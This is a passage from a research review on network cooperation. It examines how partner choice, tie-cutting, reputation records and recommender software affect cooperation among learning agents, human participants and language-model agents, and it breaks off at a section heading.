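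Where defection won, some agents switched from Out-for-Tat to staying with everyone. The paper calls this loyalty and attributes it to the risk that a random replacement would be worse. But with these payoffs, a defector can't do worse by leaving another defector, because it already earns zero from that tie. It also can't expect to do better when hardly any cooperators remain, so the agents that stayed may have been indifferent between staying and leaving.

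In Fan and colleagues' model, 100 agents learned, rather than imitated, whether to cooperate, whether to cut a tie and whether to accept a new one. The software proposed random pairs, and a new tie required both agents' consent. When deciding whether to accept a stranger, an agent knew only its own last action. Agents learned to accept everyone and leave defectors afterwards. The right to refuse partners had no effect because agents had no information about strangers.

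Even so, every agent eventually cooperated when rewiring and play were equally frequent. If agents could never rewire, cooperation stayed below 20%.

When rewiring was less frequent, cooperation fell to about 40% with between 1 and 6 chances to rewire per 100 games, but rose to about 95% with one per 1,000. Fan and colleagues attribute the recovery to agents having few neighbours by then. Everyone starts with ties to all 99 others, and even at the slowest rate each pair comes up for rewiring about 40 times in a full run, which is enough to thin out the network. Weng and Lee found a similar dip at intermediate intervals, but their agents kept an average of four ties throughout, so the causes may differ.

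### When agents choose but can't leave

Two studies from 2026 returned to agents that choose their partners. Both suggest that choice is less reliable than leaving.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, by Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 30 agents picked partners without seeing everyone's last action. When agents knew only how others had treated them, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The figure rose above 40% when the agent that was picked also learned from the encounter whether to pick that partner in future, and above 90% when one random bystander also witnessed each game.

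Personal experience was not enough for the agents in this model, though it is all that agents following Out-for-Tat have to go on. One difference is that agents in this model can't refuse to play. A cooperator can stop picking a defector, but the defector can keep picking the cooperator, whose only defence is to defect in return. Under Out-for-Tat, either side can end the relationship. A follow-up study could let the agents in this model refuse to play and test whether they still need bystanders.

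More information about possible partners can also help exploiters. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, let 32 agents see the last one, five or ten actions of possible partners. Cooperation ended up at similar levels, but it took about 100,000 rounds to peak when agents saw five or ten actions, compared with about 50,000 when they saw one. Unlike a single cooperative action, a longer record reveals whether an agent always cooperates or would retaliate, because retaliators have some defections in their past. Exploiters could therefore seek out the agents that never retaliate.

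When agents could also identify each other individually but saw only one past action, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. Son and colleagues attribute this to defectors having less to learn. A defector needs to find just one victim, while a popular cooperator has to learn separately how to treat each agent that exploits it. When agents saw five or ten past actions, mutual cooperation recovered to more than 50%.

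The table lists what agents learned about partners in each study. Agents also learned whether to cooperate in every study except the one by Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, where they imitated others.

| Study | What agents learned about partners | Source of new partners | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | To choose | Own pick | Predominant after about 15,000 episodes |
| Ueshima and colleagues | To leave and reconnect | Only one possible partner | None from scratch, but sustained if one agent always cooperates and both can rewire every round |
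| Leung and Turrini | To leave | Random | Nearly 80%, later about 85% |
| Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini | To leave | Random | Full if rewiring is fast enough |
| Fan and colleagues | To leave, and to accept every stranger | Random, with mutual consent | Full when rewiring is as frequent as play |
| Leung, Turrini and colleagues | To choose | Own pick | Below 20% with personal experience only, above 90% with a bystander |
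| Son and colleagues | To choose | Own pick | Below 30% with identities and one past action, above 50% with identities and longer records |

### What does choosing a partner add?

Agents can reach high levels of cooperation by leaving defectors and drawing replacements at random. The main disadvantage compared with seeking out cooperators is that it takes longer.

A cooperator can lose a lot during that time if cooperators are rare. If a tenth of strangers cooperate, it meets nine defectors on average before it finds another cooperator. In the donation game with b = 100 and c = 50, it loses 450 units to them and needs nine rounds of mutual cooperation to earn those units back. If half of strangers cooperate, it meets one defector on average and recovers its loss in a single round. An agent that can recognise cooperators avoids the loss in both cases. This is the same effect as the 1/f advantage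 of targeted rules in the tie-counting model.

The delay can also become permanent, because even good pairs eventually break up when a partner moves away or defects by mistake. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues noted in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* that defectors in large populations may escape punishment by roving from partner to partner. To do this, they need a steady supply of cooperators looking for new partners.

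The example at the start of this section can include such break-ups. Suppose each pair of cooperators has a probability q of splitting up after every round. If half of the population cooperates, assortment no longer approaches 1 but settles at

$$p_C - p_D = \frac{1-\sqrt{q}}{1+\sqrt{q}}$$

With q = 10%, assortment is 0.52, so cooperators earn more than defectors if b/c exceeds about 1.9. If only a tenth of the population cooperates, the same break-up rate gives an assortment of 0.35, and b/c has to exceed 2.9. If cooperators could always find each other at once, assortment would be 1 in both cases, and any b/c above 1 would be enough. Targeted choice therefore makes a lasting difference when relationships are short, and a larger one when cooperators are rare.

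Learning agents often face this situation early on. In the studies by Leung and Turrini and by Fan and colleagues, defection took over within the first 500 episodes, and cooperation had to recover from a low level. It might recover much faster if agents could recognise the few remaining cooperators. But exploiters could recognise them too, as they did in the early phase of Anastassacos and colleagues' simulations.

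None of these studies directly measures the benefit of choosing new partners over drawing them at random. Cooperation took hold after about 15,000 episodes when Anastassacos and colleagues' agents chose their partners, and mutual cooperation became the most common outcome after about 20,000 when Leung and Turrini's agents could only leave. But the two studies used different payoffs, learning methods and numbers of partners, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of choice. In Weng and Lee's closer comparison, targeting added little once Q-learners could decide when to leave, except at intermediate intervals. A cleaner experiment would let unpaired agents in Leung and Turrini's model pick partners from the pool instead of drawing them at random, with and without the right to refuse. Some runs should start with many cooperators and others with very few, since choice ought to matter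 most when cooperators are rare.

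## Do people and language models seek cooperators, and what must they know?

People seek out cooperators when they can see how strangers have behaved, but doing so may add little to cooperation. In most experiments where people could change their ties, they could also look up possible partners' past behaviour, so either ability could explain the result. In *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018) separated the two by putting 2,675 participants in fixed or changeable networks and varying how much each person knew about the others' reputations. They found that reputations guided the choice of partners, but that cooperation depended only on whether people could change their ties. Cooperation was very high in changeable networks even when people knew nothing about strangers.

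People need a say in the changes, though. The large human experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also had a version that reshuffled everyone's neighbours each round. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) gives the average cooperation rates. People cooperated 37% of the time on the fixed grid and 29% with reshuffled neighbours. On the uneven network, the rates were 41% and 32%. So turnover that nobody chose did not help, and probably did some harm.

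Melamed and colleagues (2018) also found that when people could act differently towards each partner, they cooperated as much in fixed networks as in changeable ones. In most experiments, players must take the same action towards all their neighbours, which may therefore explain some of the benefit of rewiring. But in two other experiments that allowed separate actions, people still cooperated more when they could change partners.

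### When new partners cost money

Bednarik's doctoral thesis, *Theoretical and empirical analysis of the evolution of cooperation* (2014), describes an experiment, run with Katrin Fehl and Dirk Semmann, that charged players for new partners. It involved 400 students in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four conditions. Everyone started with three partners. If two partners both cooperated, each earned €0.25, and if both defected, neither earned anything. If only one cooperated, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator lost €0.10. The game lasted 30 rounds, but players did not know this in advance.

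One condition had fixed ties. In the others, either partner could end a tie after any round, and the software then drew new partners at random from the people with an open place. A new partner cost nothing in one of these conditions, €0.10 in another and €0.50 in the third.

| | Free | €0.10 | €0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of broken ties that were to defectors** | 83% | 90% | 91% |
| **Ties broken after mutual cooperation** | 12 of 5,040 | 1 of 4,828 | 1 of 4,706 |
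| **Defection against a defector whose tie stayed in place** | 65% | 75% | 72% |

People broke fewer ties at higher prices. At €0.50 they broke only 2.5% of their ties, so the network hardly changed between rounds. They still cooperated about 20% more than people with fixed ties, and cooperation did not differ significantly among the three prices.

Bednarik concludes that the option to leave is enough to make people cooperate, because they don't want to lose their partners, and that sorting plays only a minor role. Consistent with this, people cooperated with a new partner more often when they had to pay €0.50 for one than when new partners were free.

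This seriously challenges the assortment account. If the threat of leaving is enough to sustain cooperation, cooperation could be high even in a network where cooperators never sort together. The reconnection rule would then matter much less, because the threat would affect behavior before anyone looks for a new partner.

### Can sorting still explain the gain?

Ten players with three partners each share only 15 ties, so a break rate of 2.5% per round comes to about 11 broken ties per group over 30 rounds, with each player losing about two. Most of the breaks happened early in the game, and nine in ten ended a tie with a defector. This could have been enough to separate many of the cooperators from defectors within the first ten rounds, leaving people little reason to change partners afterwards. Bednarik reports no measure of assortment, so we can't tell whether this happened.

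The price also changed the threat of losing a partner. A player who defects against a cooperator gains an extra €0.15 in that round. If a replacement costs €0.50, a 30% chance of losing the partner cancels this gain. If the replacement is free, the defector risks only getting a worse partner. But the €0.50 price also makes the partner less likely to leave, because the partner must pay it too. A higher price therefore makes losing a partner worse but less likely, and cooperation may have stayed level because these effects happened to offset each other.

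Among people, as under Out-for-Tat, cooperators can end up together without searching for one another. In the experiment by Fehl and colleagues, people mainly broke ties with defectors, which produced clusters made up mostly of cooperators. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* (Melamed, Simpson and Harrell, 2017) reported a similar pattern among 360 people in networks of 12. A player who dropped a partner got a random stranger as a replacement and no information about that person. Players dropped 41% of partners who defected and 15% of those who cooperated.

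Weeks before the game, the researchers used a questionnaire to classify people as prosocial (also valuing what others get) or egoistic. In mixed groups, prosocial people gained about half a tie on average over 12 rounds, while egoists lost about a third of one. By the end, prosocial people's networks were also 15.6% more homophilous, although nobody could have picked similar partners on purpose.

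The same experiment shows, however, that sorting people by disposition isn't enough. Groups made up entirely of prosocial people, which were perfectly sorted from the start, still cooperated much more when they could change partners. Melamed and colleagues suggest that trust was the reason. In a fixed network, one cautious defection could set off a cycle of retaliation between two people who would both have preferred to cooperate. Such cycles were 75% less likely when people could change partners.

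Egoists also lose money when a good partner leaves, so if the threat of leaving were the whole explanation, they should respond to it too. The paper reports that changeable ties raised cooperation only among prosocial people, but I would put less weight on this than the paper does. In groups of a single type, changeable ties multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 2.7 for prosocial people and about 1.9 for egoists. The estimate for egoists was not significantly different from no effect, but it also wasn't clearly different from the estimate for prosocial people.

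*The strength of dynamic ties* (Harrell, Melamed and Simpson, 2018) found that being able to alter some ties promoted cooperation even in ties that nobody could alter. Neither sorting nor the threat of leaving can work within a permanent tie, so people must carry over something from their other relationships, perhaps a habit of cooperating. The high first-round cooperation in Wang and colleagues' games suggests that people anticipate the consequences of defecting.

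Field data show that cooperators can also end up among cooperators because people adapt to those around them. *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change* (Smith et al., 2018) followed Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, who often move between camps. People in the same camp were similarly generous in a public goods game, and the camps differed from each other. The best predictor of people's generosity was how much their current campmates gave, and there was little sign that people with similar levels of generosity later chose to live together.

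These results support a modest version of the challenge. The option to leave raises cooperation partly by changing how people behave, and it also sorts them, but neither effect requires a search for cooperators. An experiment could separate the two effects by having the software restore each cut tie after three rounds. Defectors would still lose partners for a time, but the network could not stay sorted. If cooperation were as high as with permanent cuts, the threat of losing a partner would be enough to sustain it without lasting sorting.

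### What people need to know about others

People can't threaten defectors specifically unless they know who defected. In *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015) had 243 people play 25 rounds in groups of 17 to 25. Players saw either none of the others' past actions or the last one, three or five. After each round, players could cut any of their ties and propose up to five new ones, which the other person could refuse.

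Cooperation lasted only when players could see past actions. This seems to contradict Melamed and colleagues' 2018 result, but the condition without information was much stricter than theirs. Players knew how many of their neighbours had cooperated but not which ones, so they could neither seek cooperators nor drop defectors selectively. The result shows that people need some information about individuals, but not that they need information about strangers.

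Longer records helped cooperators find each other and stay together longer. Cuesta and colleagues also found that people judged a record by its share of cooperative actions and, separately, by the most recent action. A defector may therefore repair a bad record quickly by cooperating once before looking for partners.

Gallo and Yan (2015), in *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, came closer to testing the value of information about strangers. According to PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks*, 364 people took part, and cooperation was almost twice as high when they could see everyone's past actions as when they could see only those of their current partners. This conflicts with the 2018 result. One possible reason is that Gallo and Yan used a public goods game, in which players can't withhold help from one bad partner alone,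 so it is more important to check strangers first. A direct test would vary both whether players can see strangers' records and whether they can treat each partner differently.

Gallo and Yan also showed some players who was connected to whom. This had no effect on total cooperation, but when players could see both the network and everyone's reputation, cooperators formed their own community, with more cooperation and higher payoffs than the community of defectors.

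Even an accurate record of a person's last action does not show how firmly they are committed to it. Zhu (2026), in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, reanalysed an experiment with 1,462 participants, who saw a candidate's latest action before accepting or refusing a tie. People who had taken longer to decide were more likely to change their behaviour in the next round. For a typical cooperator, taking about 2.7 times as long was associated with 24% lower odds of cooperating again. Slow cooperators were also more willing than fast ones to accept defectors, although both were about equally willing to accept cooperators. Fast cooperators therefore seem to be both more reliable and choosier, but other players could not see decision times.

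### When people must pay to check

Getting information about strangers often takes time or money. An employer has to call a candidate's references, for example, and a bank has to check a borrower's credit history. *Know Thy Neighbor* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2014) tested what happens when players must pay for such information.

In each of 15 rounds, players first chose whether to cooperate. They could then cut one tie or ask for a random new partner, but not both. Before accepting a new tie, they could choose to learn what the other person had done in that round. This information was free in one condition, cost about half of what a cooperator earned from another cooperator in another, and cost nearly all of it in the third.

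| Price of checking a candidate | Free | About half the gain | Nearly all the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation in the last round** | About 80% | About 55% | About 35% |
| **How often cooperators checked** | 95% | Below 80% | About 60% |
| **Average number of partners at the end** | About 6 | About 5 | Below 4 |

Cooperation started just below 50% in all three conditions. At the middle price, groups ended up either with a clear majority of cooperators or with many defectors and a few poorly connected cooperators, so the average of 55% describes neither kind of group well. The experiment had only 12 runs, so we can't tell how often each outcome would occur.

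In the donation game with b = 100 and c = 50, a cooperator that accepts a stranger without checking loses 50 units if the stranger defects, and can cut the tie afterwards. If a check costs 25 units, paying for it is cheaper than trial and error only when more than half of the candidates defect. If it costs 45 units, more than nine in ten must defect. This calculation ignores that players in the experiment who cut a tie could not also look for a new partner in that round. Still, it suggests that many cooperators who linked without checking at the high price were behaving sensibly.

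Skipping a check may make sense for one cooperator but be bad for the group. When a cooperator checks a potential partner and turns away a defector, defection becomes less profitable. This benefits everyone, but only the cooperator who checked pays for it, so checking is itself a social dilemma. Defectors almost stopped checking once they had to pay for it, since they lost nothing by linking to another defector.

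### Unreliable and false records

Records can also be wrong. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues studied this in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks* (2022). In their experiment, 384 students played in groups of 12 for at least 25 rounds and could see each other's last five actions. Both players had to agree to form a new tie. In half of the groups, the software had a 15% chance each round of reversing a player's choice. Other players saw only the resulting action, so they could not tell a deliberate defection from an accident.

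The researchers also varied the rewiring rate by letting either 9% or 50% of pairs reconsider their tie in each round. The table gives the share of all possible pairs that had a tie and in which both members meant to cooperate.

| | No errors | 15% errors |
|---|---|---|
| **9% of pairs per round** | 25.5% | 14.4% |
| **50% of pairs per round** | 28.5% | 19.8% |

Errors significantly reduced cooperation at both rewiring rates. Faster rewiring raised cooperation slightly, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only eight groups per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is another reason to doubt that faster rewiring reliably increases cooperation.

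At the faster rate, errors made players more forgiving. They were less likely to drop partners who had cooperated at most once in the last five rounds, and more likely to propose ties to strangers with such records. Defectors therefore stayed among cooperators, and cooperators did not form clusters. At the slower rate, where players had few chances to change ties, errors mainly made them less likely to defect in response to defection. Errors also gave players with very cooperative records an excuse to defect, and they did so more often than such players in groups without errors.

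Some of this forgiveness was probably misplaced. A player who always means to cooperate has a 56% chance of showing at least one defection in five rounds, so it would be a mistake to drop someone for a single defection. But such a player has only about a 0.2% chance of showing four or five. Bad luck hardly ever explains a record that poor, although the player may have been retaliating against others.

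Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021) point out in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* that people can also have strategic reasons to spread false gossip, which raises the question of what keeps reputations accurate.

A simple calculation shows how much cheating a network can tolerate. Suppose half of the population cooperates, cooperators accept only partners with good records, and a share φ of defectors fake a good record. People with good records then link to each other at random, and the remaining defectors link among themselves. Assortment is

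$$p_C-p_D=\frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}$$

With b/c = 2, it falls below the required 0.5 once more than a third of defectors cheat. Successful cheats have the same partners as cooperators but don't pay c, so cheating is more profitable than cooperating whenever a fake record costs less than c per tie in each round. As with the red hats, copying would then spread cheating until records are no longer useful. A reputation system therefore has to make false records expensive or let people leave cheats quickly after one bad experience.

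### Language models that choose their ties

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), eight language-model agents played 16 rounds. Each agent started with $1.00 and could pay $0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour $0.10. The software then offered the agent the chance to drop a neighbour or add a stranger, and told it what that neighbour or stranger had done in the last round. The table shows how often agents cooperated when all eight ran on the same model.

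| Model | Small-world network | Network with hubs | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| Phi-3 | 32% | 40% | 43% |

Networks of the more cooperative models tended to gain ties, while those of less cooperative models such as Gemma 3 lost them. This suggests that the agents preferred cooperators, but Fardnia and colleagues don't report how often the agents accepted or dropped cooperators and defectors. The experiment also had no condition with fixed ties, so it can't show whether partner choice raised cooperation.

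Fardnia and colleagues credit random networks with promoting cooperation, but the networks also differed in density. In the runs that mixed all four models, agents started with an average of 6.25 neighbours in the small-world network, 3.5 in the network with hubs and 2.5 in the random one. Cooperation rates were 66%, 70% and 76%, respectively. Having fewer neighbours could explain the higher cooperation just as well as randomness.

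The wording of the instructions had a larger effect. Agents cooperated 65% of the time with neutral instructions, 93% when asked to maximise society's wealth, and 89% when asked to maximise their own. Perhaps the agents asked to maximise their own wealth reasoned that cooperating would attract partners, or perhaps any stated goal made agents more cooperative. Cooperation rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

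Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave agents written reputations. The 20 agents ran on GPT-4o mini and started without ties. After each encounter, an agent assessed in writing its partner and how it thought others saw it, then decided whether to keep the partner for future rounds. Agents could also gossip. The researchers ran each of three games five times and removed parts of the system in turn.

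| | Prisoner's dilemma | Joining an energy-saving programme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full system** | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| **No gossip** | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| **No reputations** | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| **Neither** | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputations made a large difference to cooperation, though the paper's text slightly overstates it. The text says that cooperation fell below 20% without reputations, but this happened only when gossip was missing too. Gossip added little to the full system, perhaps because it rarely contained warnings. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of it was positive.

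Cooperative agents formed clusters and left those with poor reputations isolated, much as people do. But it isn't clear that this sorting caused the cooperation. An agent that has just described how others see it may cooperate because that fits the description, whoever its partner is. Ren and colleagues could test this by keeping the reputations but assigning partners at random.

Language models may not use reputations as people do. *CoopEval*, a 2026 test of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, found that reputation worked much less well than repeated play with the same partner. Models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history yet. They also cooperated slightly less when given more detail about a partner's past.

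Models may also choose partners for reasons other than cooperation. *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024) found that when models chose links in real social networks, similarity was the most important factor overall, ahead of popularity and shared contacts. The study involved no social dilemma, so it doesn't show whether models would still prefer similar partners who defected.

Many language models hardly respond to whether a relationship will continue. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with models from five families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when their partner changed every round. Most of the models showed no such drop. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) likewise found that models kept to nearly fixed habits of contributing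 instead of adjusting to their partners. If people cooperate because they fear losing a good partner, simulations can't show how that fear works when the models in them act the same whether or not they will keep a partner.

A model can match the average human cooperation rate and still have such problems. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested nine models with downloadable weights on the networks from Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment, where no one could choose partners. The best match, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the early decline in cooperation and the later levelling off. But its agents responded differently to their neighbours' behaviour, and on the grid their individual cooperation rates varied too little, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.17 among people. This gap was much smaller on the uneven network. Partner choice depends on differences between individuals,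 as in the variance condition for Out-for-Tat.

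## What happens when software suggests the new ties?

Social networks, job sites and marketplaces all suggest people to connect with. Their software can track how everyone behaves and apply one reconnection rule to the whole network, which no single agent can do. In most of the rewiring experiments described so far, the software picked pairs at random. When suggestions depend on behaviour, cooperation can end up much higher or much lower than with random suggestions, even if people are free to decline.

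### Recommenders in a simulated dilemma

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) adds a recommender to the model of Santos and colleagues. Agents still cut ties only with defectors and copy neighbours who earn more, but the recommender picks their new partners. They play the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1.

| What the recommender suggests | To a cooperator leaving a defector | To a defector leaving a defector | Cooperation compared with random suggestions |
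|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators** | A cooperator | A cooperator | Higher |
| **Agents of the same type** | A cooperator | A defector | Lower |
| **Defectors** | A defector | A defector | Lower |

Suggesting partners of the same type did worse than suggesting random ones, which Carvalho had not expected. Carvalho proposed, but did not test, that same-type suggestions separate the two types and so make it harder for defectors to convert.

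This is plausible because agents in this model copy only their neighbours. Same-type suggestions replace mixed ties but never reduce the number of ties between defectors, whereas a random suggestion sometimes links a defector to a cooperator.

In Weng and Lee's simulations, by contrast, seeking similar partners led to more cooperation than reconnecting at random at short and moderate intervals. Their agents learned from their own rewards, so a defector could learn to cooperate without a cooperating neighbour to copy.

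Good suggestions didn't remove the need for fast rewiring. None of the recommenders brought the population close to full cooperation at W = 1, where agents review ties as often as they reconsider their behaviour. In later runs with 1,000 agents, 52% cooperated at the end when the recommender suggested random cooperators, 6% when it suggested random agents, and none with the original local search.

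A platform's operator may also want something other than cooperation. Carvalho used reinforcement learning to train some recommenders to maximise the final number of cooperators and others to maximise requests for new partners, a stand-in for user engagement. Agents make these requests only when they have a defecting partner, so defection increases the reward of recommenders trained to maximise them. Those recommenders usually left few cooperators, although about half the agents still cooperated in networks of 30.

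Competition between recommenders helped cooperation somewhat. When agents could copy the recommender of a neighbour who earned more, the recommender that suggested cooperators spread from 10% of agents to just over half, and between 36% and 47% of agents cooperated at the end. These figures may not be fully reliable, because Carvalho reports up to 418,000 rewirings per run despite a stated limit of 100,000 steps.

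### Helping people leave or helping them meet

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, tested software suggestions for new ties on people. Groups of 16 played 30 rounds, and a cooperator paid $0.05 per neighbour to give each one $0.10. In every round, the software let people reconsider 5% of all pairs. As in Shirado's earlier experiment, people could form a tie without the other person's consent.

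In most conditions, each person also had a tie to one bot, a simple program that always cooperated. Some bots offered their human neighbour an extra chance to change a tie with another person, which raised the rewiring rate from 5% to 16%. The conditions differed in which changes the bots offered. Each row of the table covers eight groups.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the last round |
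|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a random tie | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new tie to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cutting a tie to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Random offers were enough to stop the decline, probably because they added chances to rewire. The bots' own cooperation can't explain the result, because bots that cooperated without offering changes didn't help, and neither did bots that played Tit-for-Tat.

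Introducing people to cooperators did no better than having no bots. The bots made these offers to defectors too, and cooperators could not refuse the new ties. In Carvalho's model, an agent gains a cooperating neighbour only by replacing a defector it has just left, but here the new ties were added to the old ones. Having more neighbours in total also made people less likely to cooperate, given the same number of cooperating neighbours.

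Offers to cut ties with defectors worked best, even when people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots. The rise of 19 percentage points probably overstates the benefit, because these groups happened to start low. The rise is about 11 points when measured from the average starting level of 68.2% across the main conditions.

This comparison suggests that leaving bad partners matters more than finding good ones. But one kind of offer only removed ties and the other only added them, so part of the difference may come from the number of ties. A fairer test would offer people a swap, replacing a defector with either a cooperator or a random person.

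Introductions can help if they connect cooperators with each other. In eight further groups, Shirado and Christakis used a single bot with five ties. The bot cut its own ties to defectors and formed new ones with cooperators. If a cooperating neighbour had ties to defectors, the bot offered to cut one of them. It offered to introduce that neighbour to another cooperator only when everyone the neighbour was tied to cooperated. Cooperation was significantly higher than without a bot, even though introductions eventually made up more than half of the bot's interventions. These introductions didn't give defectors new people to exploit.

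### A planner that kept defectors connected

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) used a neural network that learned which ties to recommend making or breaking. This "planner" received the players' whole network and everyone's last action. The researchers trained it on simulated players fitted to data from human groups, rewarding it for the players' earnings and the quality of its recommendations. They then tested it on groups of 16 people, who could reject any recommendation. Each group played 15 rounds with the same payoffs as in Shirado and Christakis's experiment.

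| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None, with fixed ties | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random changes to 30% of pairs | 13 | 57.0% |
| Clustering: separates defectors from cooperators, then links cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned | 13 | 77.7% |

Cooperation started at 69.5% on average and rose only with the learned planner. The published counts imply that the learned planner recommended changing about 29% of pairs per round. It didn't simply recommend more changes than the random planner.

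The software recommended nearly every missing tie between cooperators and advised breaking every tie between defectors. For pairs of one cooperator and one defector, it recommended 58% of the missing ties and advised breaking half of the existing ones. It was more lenient toward defectors early on: the average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to link with a cooperator in the first four rounds and 0.9 in the last four.

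The planner therefore did not isolate defectors from cooperators, but defectors had fewer partners. Over all rounds, the counts imply that 82% of cooperators' partners and 84% of defectors' partners had cooperated, so assortment was about zero. By the end, cooperators had about six more ties each than defectors and made up 97% of the network's densely connected core, while defectors were mostly at the edge.

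### Why would defectors start to cooperate?

Defectors earned at least as much as cooperators on average throughout, so higher earnings for cooperators weren't the reason. Suppose a group has 12 cooperators and four defectors, and each defector has ties to six cooperators and no defectors. Each cooperator then has, on average, two defecting neighbours. If each also has ten cooperating neighbours, a cooperator earns $0.40 per round and a defector $0.60.

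People's responses to their neighbours are a better explanation. In the curves that Shirado and colleagues fitted to their 2013 data, a defector's chance of switching to cooperation is about 59% if all their neighbours cooperate, but only 10% if none do. A cooperator's chance of switching to defection is about 5% if all their neighbours cooperate and 11% if ten out of 12 do. The table shows the results of applying these curves to the same 16 people in three arrangements.

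| Arrangement | Cooperators who switch | Defectors who switch | Change in number of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same mix of neighbours | 1.9 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Cooperators and defectors fully separated | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Each defector tied to six cooperators, as above | 1.3 | 2.4 | +1.0 |

The third arrangement exposes cooperators to a few defectors, but it converts many more defectors to cooperation than full separation does. The curves come from a different experiment and don't account for the number of neighbours, so the calculation shows only that the mechanism is plausible.

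It also helps reconcile the two experiments. Like the learned planner, Shirado and Christakis's bots introduced defectors to cooperators, but cooperation collapsed. Those bots never offered to cut a tie, so defectors could connect to more and more cooperators. The learned planner kept defectors' neighbourhoods small and broke up their ties to each other.

### Is separation still a good idea?

McKee and colleagues tested whether the planner's visible strategy alone could explain its success. They wrote a simple "encouragement" rule that depended only on the round and what the two players had done. For example, it recommended breaking a tie between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, cooperation rose about as much as with the learned planner.

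The greater density of the learned planner's networks is also unlikely to explain its results. Cooperation fell when a planner matched that density without regard to behaviour, and it fell steeply when a planner added as many ties as possible.

These tests are good evidence that the pattern of recommendations matters. They don't show that ties between defectors and cooperators are the crucial part, because the simple rule copied the whole pattern, including the advice to break ties between defectors. A further condition could test this by always recommending cutting ties between cooperators and defectors while keeping everything else the same.

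The experiment was also a weak test of separation, because assortment under the clustering planner was only about 0.10 at the end, far below this game's threshold of 0.5. The learned planner therefore beat only weak separation, and full separation might have done better or worse.

Shirado and Christakis's offers to cut ties with defectors led to 79.4% cooperation, about as much as the learned planner achieved. It's unclear why the clustering planner, based on their approach, reached only 61.2%. Shirado and Christakis's groups played twice as many rounds, and everyone started with a cooperating bot as a neighbour, which may have helped.

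I think people can reach high cooperation without separating defectors from cooperators, but separation may still be a good choice when defectors won't change. Keeping committed defectors tied to cooperators only gives the defectors people to exploit. The learned planner's approach might also fail with agents that learn from their own rewards, since defection still earned at least as much reward as cooperation.

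### Steering a network without choosing its ties

Two studies from 2026 continue this work but leave the ties alone. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, place bots at random in a fixed network where the other agents copy successful neighbours. Even bots that do nothing can help, because they leave each agent with fewer neighbours who can exploit it. If bots fill a share p of the positions, the condition for cooperation to be more common than defection falls from b/c > k to

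$$\frac{b}{c} > k - p(k-1)$$

With four neighbours and b/c = 2, such bots must fill more than two thirds of the positions. If the bots reward cooperation and punish defection, one third is enough. Too many bots reduce cooperation, because they keep cooperators from clustering and keep defectors from meeting cooperators they could copy. In simulations with b/c = 3.5, cooperation peaked when bots filled 40% to 50% of the positions.

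Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, trained a planner to divide the resources that simulated neighbours produce together. In networks with hubs, cooperation rose to nearly 100% under the planner, fell to almost zero when everyone got an equal share, and settled at about 50% when shares were proportional to contributions. The planner's approach resembled a simple rule that protects agents with few ties from running out of resources, rewards contributions by those with a moderate number, and redistributes resources around hubs. As with the learned planner for ties, the best treatment of an agent depended on its place in the network.

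Suggestions can change how much people interact as well as with whom. In Jensen, Busch and colleagues (2023), *Nudging cooperation among agents in an experimental social network*, students in groups of 25 paid to exchange information. For the first five rounds, two of the four groups saw suggested contacts, chosen without regard to behaviour. After 51 rounds, their average profit was almost twice that of the other two groups, and about half of their inquiries still went to the suggested people long after the suggestions had stopped. But the extra profit came from sending more messages, not from the structure of the suggested network. Studies of recommenders therefore need a condition with the same number of suggestions but randomly chosen targets, which both experiments on cooperation included.

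### Suggestions based on similarity can polarize opinion

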